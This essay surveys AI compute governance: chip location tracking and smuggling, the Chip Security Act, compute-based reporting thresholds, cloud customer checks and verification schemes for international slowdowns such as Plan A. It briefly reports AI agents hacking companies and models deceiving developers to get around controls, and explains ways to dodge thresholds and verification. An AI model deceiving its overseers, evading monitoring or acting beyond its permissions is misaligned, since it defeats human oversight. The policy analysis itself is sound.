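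Feldgoise said that ping-based verification has serious limitations and that physical inspections should supplement it, especially to follow up on suspicious results. He expects tracking to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but he thinks no one can know how much smuggling the extra expense would deter. He also thinks no enforcement system could stop smuggling completely, so the realistic aim is to break up large smuggling rings.

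That is a reasonable standard for export controls. It may also be good enough for a slowdown, if a dangerous training run needs tens of thousands of chips and smugglers can move only a few at a time without attracting attention. But the estimate of 450,000 chips smuggled in two years suggests that they can move far more.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a matching bill in the House of Representatives. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version unanimously in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main provisions of that version:

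- Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, or transfer within or between foreign countries. The mechanism has to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.
- Within the same year, the department must issue a rule requiring reports to BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there are signs of tampering.
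- The department must assess more advanced mechanisms within two years. It may then require them, and has up to two further years to do so.
- The department may keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip, but does not have to.

The bill does not prescribe a technology. A mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as a periodic audit, so inspections are optional. Rehman reads the bill as leaving the choice of mechanism to the Commerce Department. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, which supports the bill, expects companies to choose.

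In July 2025 several industry groups, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a technical review before any legislation. In March 2026 the association described the requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, recalled the private reaction of Nvidia's representatives as "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays this account from Foster's interview with *MIT Technology Review*. He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Still, the H100 demonstration and Nvidia's own product make it hard to argue that basic tracking is infeasible. The association has a stronger case that tracking is untested, since nobody has run such a system against determined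 smugglers at full scale.

Other opponents worry that tracking would create security "backdoors" or put off foreign customers. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the bill, replies that companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

Rehman, who says she has no legal background, thinks the bill is too weak. Periodic inspections need not be random, and an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. She also objects to the deadlines. The original bill allowed 180 days for the basic requirement, and the committee extended that to a year. If the bill becomes law this month, the basic requirement could come as late as December 2027 and the advanced mechanisms as late as December 2030. She would make the registry compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty.

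Her point about the registry seems the most important for compute governance as insurance, because without one, inspectors and landmark servers have no complete list of chips to check. The bill also covers only chips abroad, so a government that wanted to slow down its own developers would need a separate system at home.

The bill is now close to becoming law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported the move to include it and two other export-control measures. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Scott's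 was the last approval needed. As of 4 December, the negotiators had not released the text.

Faisal describes the bill as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If the final text allows inventory software instead of location tracking, companies could comply using a kind of tool that the CSET researchers judged insecure.

### What a chip's location leaves out

Even perfect location tracking would not show what a chip is doing or for whom. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) gives the example of a chip in Singapore. An American firm might be using it for cloud services, or a middleman linked to China might be using it, along with many others, to train a model. Hoefer, a government relations strategist, would rather Congress focus on who buys chips and how they use them.

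CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that both companies have Chinese owners. If their chips are in California, a location check will correctly place them in the United States and raise no alarm. Chinese developers have also rented advanced chips in data centres outside China, where every chip can be in the location its export licence specifies.

Chip location is an even weaker indicator of the pace of AI development. A data centre can switch from serving customers to training a new frontier model without moving any chips, so its responses to a landmark server would stay the same.

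## How reporting thresholds and cloud customer checks work

Reporting thresholds put a duty on the developer that trains a model, and know-your-customer (KYC) checks put one on the cloud company that rents out the chips. Both depend on counting the operations in a training run.

### Counting the operations

Developers commonly estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

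Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training data. As each token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models the formula counts only the parameters used.

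Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4×10¹¹) × (4×10¹³) = 9.6×10²⁵ FLOP. That is 4% below the 10²⁶ threshold that three American states have adopted.

The other way to calculate a run's total operations is to multiply the number of chips by their rated speed, the length of the run, and the share of the rated speed they achieve. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit speed. At 40% utilisation, it completes about 3.4×10²¹ operations in 100 days, so finishing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time takes roughly 29,000 H100s. A regulator who has the figures for both methods can check one result against the other.

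A hundred days would leave time to react, but the largest sites are now much faster. At Lee's figure of 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month, one Microsoft site could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about six days if the whole site worked on a single run. Lee expects another Microsoft site, in Wisconsin, to manage more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027, which would cut the time to well under a day.

Most developers keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. When Epoch AI lacks both the model's size and the hardware details, it infers training compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, took 7.9×10²⁴ FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5×10²⁵, which would have wrongly put it above the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Enforcing a threshold therefore requires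 either a legal duty to disclose training compute or inspectors who can see the records.

### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that Article 51(2) uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risk", whose providers must evaluate them and assess the risks. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

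California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) counts the first training run plus any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. California's SB 53 also counts all of these, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

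| Law | Training compute | Takes effect | Who has the heaviest duties | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | August 2025 for general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk | Without undue delay |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | January 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | 72 hours |
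| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | 72 hours |

In Illinois, a developer's duties increase with its revenue. Any developer that trains a model above the threshold must publish a short report when it releases the model, covering, for example, the model's intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue has further duties. From 2028 it must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it does. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models.

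New York originally based the heavier duties on compute spending. Its legislature replaced that test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A revenue test exempts small companies from the heavier duties, but also any well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet, however large its training runs.

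For a government that wants the option of slowing AI development, the timing of these reports is a bigger problem. The Illinois report is due when a developer releases a model, after training has ended. The quarterly summaries could reveal a powerful model earlier, but only if the developer has assessed the risk of using it internally. Only the European law ties notice to training compute, and the two weeks it allows for giving notice could be longer than the training run.

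The Illinois definition of a critical incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm qualifies if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but it requires evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk. An AI agent could break into several companies without meeting any of these tests.

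California's SB 53 did not cover the hacking by OpenAI's agents, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this gap a mistake.

### How many models cross each line

Epoch AI's list runs to mid-2025 and has 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP. It also names 22 that probably fell short. Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6×10²⁶) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a "speculative" 1.5×10²⁶), have estimates above 10²⁶. Grok 4, which came out later, brings the total to three. The true number could be higher, since several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate.

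These counts treat a model and its later variants as one. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI counted models the same way and forecast about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

The forecasts for the higher threshold may be too high. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that some were well below that figure. The total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.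 Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from prices and chip counts, replied there that Anthropic's largest models could still be above the threshold. But he had previously guessed about 3×10²⁶ FLOP for a group of Claude models, some of which now appear to be below 10²⁶.

### What a cloud provider can find out

Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips, their cloud providers already know a good deal about the scale of their work. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government use this knowledge. The government would set a compute threshold and adjust it over time. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report the high-risk ones.

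The California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed, would have required operators of computing clusters to check customers who used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. Operators would have had to establish each customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment, and assess whether the customer meant to deploy such a model. SB 53 has no equivalent. New York's law also does not cover companies that only host other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). However, an American export rule of November 2026 gives some data centres a reason to find out whether their customers are Chinese.

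A provider bills by the chip-hour, so it can easily measure how much a customer rents. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s takes about 70 million chip-hours under the assumptions above, too many to rent by accident. But the provider doesn't automatically know how much computation the chips perform in that time. At their full rated speed on 8-bit numbers, about 5,900 H100s could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, instead of the 29,000 needed under those assumptions. A rule that assumes maximum performance would therefore cover many customers who never come close to the threshold, while one that assumes typical performance would miss an unusually efficient customer.

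The provider can also roughly guess the type of work from internet traffic, as Heim and colleagues pointed out. Reinforcement learning is probably harder to recognise, because the model spends much of the run generating answers, as it would for users. The provider can't tell from any of this what the model is learning to do.

A customer who wants to avoid a report can divide the work among providers. Four providers could each rent out 7,300 H100s for 100 days, and each would record only a quarter of a 10²⁶ run. Training one model across four sites is awkward because the chips have to exchange updates constantly over slower connections. It is much easier to divide the work by stage, doing the initial training with one provider, then copying the weights to another for reinforcement learning. The weights of a 400-billion-parameter model take up about 800 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, which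 is small by data-centre standards.

Banks face the same problem with customers who split large cash deposits to stay below a reporting limit. American law makes the splitting itself a crime, and banks send their reports to one agency, which can combine them. Cloud KYC would need something similar, because no provider can combine its records with its competitors'.

Resellers make it harder to add up how much compute each customer uses. If a company rents 30,000 chips from a cloud provider and sublets them to twenty tenants, only that company knows who the tenants are. KYC duties therefore have to apply to resellers too, including those in other countries, which is one reason Egan and Heim want international coordination. A tenant can also hide its identity behind a shell company, much as buyers of smuggled chips do. KYC does not cover a developer such as Google that trains on its own chips,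 so a government would have to place a separate duty on owners of large clusters.

### Models that stay below the line

Distillation trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, giving it much of the larger model's ability for a fraction of the compute. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that New York's original law covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. The final version adopts California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and that definition has no distillation clause.

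On a plain reading, the compute used to train the larger model does not count toward the smaller one. The developer of the larger model still has duties, but a different company that distils it may have none. Cloud checks would not help much either, because training a distilled model with 10²⁴ FLOP takes only about 290 H100s for 100 days, which is an ordinary order for a cloud company.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model much stronger without much change in its initial training, or pretraining. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), discusses the evidence in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives the figures. OpenAI's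 GPT-4o and o1 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

The state laws handle this better than a limit on pretraining loss would, because they count the operations used in reinforcement learning. They will cover a model if the extra training pushes its total over the threshold, but not if a modest amount of reinforcement learning produces a large gain while the total stays below it.

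Reporting thresholds and cloud customer checks both miss heavy use of compute to run a model after training. A 400-billion-parameter model needs about two operations per parameter to produce a token, or 8×10¹¹ FLOP. Writing 10 million tokens of attempts at one hard problem would therefore take 8×10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of the compute used to train the model. That equals less than six hours of one H100's computing power at 40% utilisation. The laws do not count these operations, and counting them would make no practical difference. A cloud provider would notice this only if someone did it on a huge scale.

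The state laws impose no duties for the model in the opening calculation, which used 9.6×10²⁵ FLOP. Another 4×10²⁴ FLOP of fine-tuning would bring it to the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, but a developer can leave room for that fine-tuning by making the original run slightly smaller. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that a company can build some of the most capable models in the world below 10²⁶ FLOP by training efficiently, without trying to evade the threshold.

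### Is training compute a good enough filter?

Critics say these cases result from a basic mistake of regulating an input when the danger comes from what a model can do. In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute was a sound proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler (2024) took up her objection in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study of what such thresholds are for. McCandlish made a similar argument in 2026. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said that relying on the compute threshold alone left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules.

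Defenders of compute thresholds mostly concede that training compute is a poor proxy for risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* calls it "only a very imperfect proxy" and recommends against basing high-stakes decisions directly on it. The paper still supports thresholds because compute is relatively easy to measure, so regulators can use it to choose which models to examine more closely. Tests of those models' capabilities would then inform the high-stakes decisions. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) similarly describes thresholds as a way to preselect potentially dangerous models.

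Compute is also useful because developers can estimate it before training starts. Kaplan would measure capabilities, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Those are more directly related to the danger, but nobody can test a model before it exists.

Epoch AI's method of inferring a model's compute from its benchmark scores is off by an average factor of 2.2. That is small when compute varies between models by many factors of ten, so compute and measured ability do go together. But Epoch AI compared models of similar efficiency and left out reasoning models such as o1 because they might not fit the pattern. Compute is a reasonable guide to which of two models is stronger if developers trained both at about the same time and in about the same way, but a fixed threshold in a statute has to work for years and across different training methods.

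The argument that the threshold is a first filter is convincing about false alarms, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses it loses little by running some tests and filing a report. It is much less convincing about dangerous models below the threshold, which never get the closer scrutiny. The European Commission can deal with some of these by designating them individually. Illinois only encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* records that California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to act on the advice.

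Lowering the threshold would cover more of them. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, and McCandlish expects the change to affect his own company more than most. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports the investor David Sacks's objection that a draft federal bill with that threshold, which he says Anthropic wrote, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". GovAI's forecast of at most 306 models by the end of 2028 makes his claim seem exaggerated for the next few years, and a revenue test could exempt startups. But a 10²⁵ threshold would still miss the distilled model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, and a threshold low enough to include it would also cover very many developers who pose no unusual danger.

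## Slowing AI development if alignment is hard

If alignment is hard, compute governance helps only when someone uses it to gain time. Knowing who is training large models does not by itself slow development. The time gained depends largely on how many developers stop together.

### Stopping alone

A company that slows down alone gains little time if its rivals keep training. Anthropic temporarily changed its pace in 2026, which Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called a good first step. But he told Fortune (2026) that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", instead of companies deciding case by case. He also wanted companies to use the extra time to build serious safeguards, which seemed to him to be still missing.

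In June, Anthropic called for a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company said that all the leading laboratories would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed.

A country can gain more time by pausing than a company can. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused as well but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are for matching the leading developers of 2025, and building a dangerous system could take longer. But Scher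 and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think that alignment may take decades, and no country can gain that much time without the others.

### From counting chips to enforcing a limit

An agreement between rivals has to work even when each expects the other to cheat. It would need five steps:

1. Count the chips, using manufacturers' sales records and visits to data centres.
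2. Have owners declare where their chips are and what they are doing.
3. Verify that the declared chips are doing what their owners say.
4. Search for undeclared chips.
5. Respond to breaches, with anything from a diplomatic protest to the destruction of a data centre.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors who count the chips at each site and install cameras to make sure that none leave. The counting could begin almost immediately and the technology is simple, but governments have to let the inspectors in. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that satellite images provide a further check because they don't depend on what companies choose to publish.

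Verifying what the chips do is much harder. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm that a model came from the training run its owner describes and that it has whatever properties the rules require. They also have to account for the rest of the site's capacity, in case the owner carried out another, undeclared run.

A data centre with 50,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation for 30 days would perform about 5×10²⁵ FLOP. If the operator can document 95% of this, about 2.6×10²⁴ FLOP is unaccounted for. That is about a quarter of the European Union's threshold for extra duties, so a treaty with a limit at that level could tolerate the gap. But it is more than twice the largest training run that Scher and colleagues would allow.

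### A ban on large training runs

Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until it is safe to do so. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models.

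These limits are very low. Training the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9×10²⁴ FLOP, almost eight times the threshold above which Scher and colleagues would ban training runs. California's reporting threshold is a hundred times higher than theirs.

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% utilisation, they would need about 18 days to perform 10²² FLOP and about five years to perform 10²⁴. Someone evading the limit could link twenty such clusters over the internet and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, if the chips could exchange updates quickly enough.

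Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that training on scattered hardware is a weak way around the rules, because the largest decentralised run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. That is reassuring if the aim is to stop frontier training, but less so for this draft, which prohibits much smaller runs. If "frontier scale" means a run like Grok 4's, 0.1% of it is 5×10²³ FLOP, half the prohibited amount.

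The coalition would have to find existing chips as well as track new ones. Scher and colleagues argue that today's chips would still be numerous enough to train a dangerous AI, even though new production will soon outnumber them. To find existing chips, the coalition would use power records, mandatory reports, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. It would also ban research that makes frontier AI more capable, since better algorithms would allow developers to do more within the same limits. Verifying that ban would mean interviewing researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

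A country that broke the rules or refused to join would first face sanctions and visa bans, and coalition members could then go further to disrupt its work. The restrictions would last until alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and other conditions were met.

Scher and colleagues want to stop development before dangerous systems exist because controlling training would not be enough afterwards. If a finished model could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to police its use too. In 2025, they thought their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that the political will did not yet exist. So they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the rest in stages.

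### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, proposed a different kind of slowdown in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four others. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July. In the scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction.

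Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the Plan A scenario but is not a listed author, describes its steps in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and then move nearly all of them to data centres that each side can audit. Companies keep developing AI there under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and use these systems for years of alignment research.

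*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the plan's four principles. Governments would gain time, publish the methods used at training sites, spread AI among several companies and countries, and make progress reversible if the deal failed.

Plan A's deepest disagreement with MIRI is over who will solve alignment. One of Plan A's authors thinks the problem might take hundreds or thousands of years at human speed, and that AIs doing the research could work much faster. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems could solve such hard problems. More capable systems would have a better chance, but building them would be riskier. They accept that the approach might work but consider it an irresponsible gamble. Nate Soares of MIRI expects people and AI systems working together to converge on wrong answers. But in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to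 Plan A*, Soares adds that trying the plan might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut down AI development.

#### The authors' estimates

Plan A estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. It separately estimates that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so 0.5% would be a million. In one branch, the covert project has about 500,000, which could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in six days at 40% utilisation.

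Plan A relies on the covert project being slow compared with everyone else. AI research uses compute for experiments as well as large training runs, and the declared projects would have hundreds of times more of it. Alexander reports the authors' calculation that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. One author still puts the chance of a covert project overtaking the projects under the deal, or being on course to, at around 20%. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

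The authors consider the collapse of the deal a bigger danger. One of them gives an international slowdown about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously declining within ten years. If the risk were constant, it would be about 7% a year, and an agreement would have only an 18% chance of lasting 25 years intact. This is a strong reason to get the benefits of a slowdown quickly, and a problem for MIRI's plan to maintain one for decades. Arms-control agreements have varied widely in how long they lasted, though. Alexander contrasts the American–Russian START treaties, which lasted for decades, with the Iran nuclear deal, which he says barely lasted two years.

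Another of the authors' judgments concerns how much good a slowdown would do. One of them estimates the chance of a great future at:

- 95% after a ten-year slowdown that follows Plan A and is well run;
- 50% after a crude ten-year slowdown, with harsh limits on compute and no exceptions for safety research;
- 20% with no slowdown.

These are one person's guesses, which someone who doubts the plan's premises has little reason to accept. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, for example, said the whole scenario seemed implausible to him because he does not think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence.

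Still, the guesses can be compared with the earlier illustrative calculation, which assumed that using the infrastructure averts 20% of the loss. If anything short of a great future counts as a loss, the crude slowdown averts 37.5% of it (30 of 80 percentage points) and the well-run one about 94% (75 of 80). But the 95% figure assumes the well-run slowdown lasts ten years. If it had an even chance of collapsing, and a collapse returned the chance of a great future to 20%, the average would be 57.5%. A collapse could also leave the world worse off than before.

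### Checking what a data centre is doing

Plan A and MIRI's draft both depend on verification, and Baker and colleagues give the fullest account of how it might work. They reviewed earlier proposals, interviewed 18 experts and identified six layers of verification.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features on chips | Chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis | The other side may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
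| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data moving between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments help estimate a site's total computation, while trusted machines repeat parts of the declared work | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
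| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other's AI work | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

The layers are meant to be largely independent, and a complete version of any one could verify compliance by itself. If each missed a violation half the time, and their failures were independent, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. In practice, some failures would coincide. For example, network taps and power meters would both miss a data centre that inspectors don't know about, so finding a secret one depends much more on informants, spies and chip records.

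Baker and colleagues thought that whistleblower programmes and interviews could provide some assurance with little preparation. They expected that a determined state could evade the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that governments could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. One version of this verification would need special-purpose hardware at each site and a separate data centre that both sides trust.

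*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. The taps compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor can later choose a piece of traffic and demand the original data. A secure facility then checks whether the data matches its hash and complies with the rules, without showing it to the rival government.

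The cost of network taps looks manageable. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at the boundary of a data centre would add less than 0.01% to its cost, and taps between the chips inside it about 0.2–1.5%. For a $10 billion site, that is under $1 million at the boundary and $20–150 million inside.

A cruder method is to slow the connections between chips, as in the 2024 proposal for chips that cannot easily join a large training cluster. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments at MIRI in which bandwidth limits separated training from inference. Another group has built a prototype that restricts the connections on existing hardware. Reinforcement learning may be harder to block this way, and it is also harder for a cloud provider to recognise.

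The six layers suit some agreements better than others. Baker and colleagues designed them to oversee thousands of chips running for several months. MIRI's ban would require inspectors to detect projects roughly a tenth as large, because about 290 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. Plan A requires less sensitive detection, because it expects a covert project to be survivable as long as it remains much smaller than the declared ones.

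### Compute overhang

Under Plan A, the world builds much more computing capacity than it uses to advance AI at full speed. If the agreement collapsed, developers could suddenly use all of it. This stored-up capacity is a compute overhang, which Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, compares to dry tinder.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* starts from Plan A's own figures. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be 25 times faster than it would have been without the deal, and if it collapsed in 2040, about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Whoever started one secretly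 might win before anyone else noticed, which would tempt every government to go first.

A reader of the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that more compute would not speed up some steps, such as an experiment that takes a week to produce a result. If such steps make up a tenth of the year, the explosion would take more than five weeks even if the other nine-tenths ran 600 times faster. The objection greatly weakens the claim about a single day, but five weeks is still very little time for governments to respond.

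Plan A's main protection is mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would stop unless the other country kept sending them encrypted permission to run. If one side cheated, the other could withhold permission and destroy the cheater's data centres.

Davidson sees three problems with the plan. Detecting a breach might take days, by which time the cheating side could have copied its models elsewhere. The cheating side might also disable the shutdown mechanism and send troops to defend its data centres. He worries most that the victim might not want to retaliate. Retaliation would invite the destruction of the victim's own data centres, and under the plan both sides would also destroy chip factories and AI-run industry, which in practice would be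 most of the physical economy.

The balance of power makes this worse for China. In the scenario, China has more than half as much compute as the United States in 2040. Each country also keeps some older compute in storage, out of the other's reach. If only the stored compute survived, China would have a tenth as much as the United States. A Chinese government would have to fear misaligned AI a great deal to accept this.

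The proposal adds compute because governments can guard chips much more easily than ideas, which leak to covert projects. Plentiful compute also lets developers use less efficient designs that are easier to monitor, such as models that reason in readable text. One author agrees that an overhang could easily make a failed slowdown more dangerous than no slowdown, and considers the preparations for destroying compute essential.

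Davidson would do the opposite, at least at first. He would stop building chips and data centres and let algorithms improve slowly. He argues that governments could add hardware later if software turned out to be too risky, but would be very reluctant to demolish existing data centres. The same reasoning favours preserving the valley before deciding whether to dam it. He admits that software progress is more likely to leak and that compute makes some safer designs possible, and he is unsure which approach is better overall.

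The overhang from a failed slowdown can do the most harm if alignment is not especially hard. If an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster could hardly make things worse. But if the risk were 10%, and compute shortages would have prevented an explosion, a failed slowdown could create a danger that would not otherwise have existed.

### Why approving safe work is harder than stopping everything

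To enforce a complete stop, inspectors mainly have to check physical facts, such as whether a large group of chips is running a training job. In a slowdown that allows some development, someone also has to decide which work is safe. The estimates of 50% for a crude slowdown and 95% for a well-run one suggest that these decisions make a large difference.

Plan A gives the example of a Chinese company that, in 2031, finds a promising way to make AI systems learn continuously while they work. This could be very profitable, but it would undermine pre-release safety tests, because a model could acquire new abilities after its release. Chinese regulators think the technique is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten each other, and eventually both countries ban it.

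*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique by a LessWrong author, objects that the plan contains no procedure for settling such disputes. Two countries can't form a majority when they disagree, and neither would want to give a third the deciding vote. Each would be giving its rival the power to wreck its economy without knowing how they would resolve disagreements by less drastic means. Radar can detect a missile launch, but judging whether an algorithm is dangerous takes experts, who often disagree.

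One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure. He argued that even without one, open research and mutual vulnerability would improve on today's race. He may be right about the outcome, but the critic was also questioning whether governments would sign.

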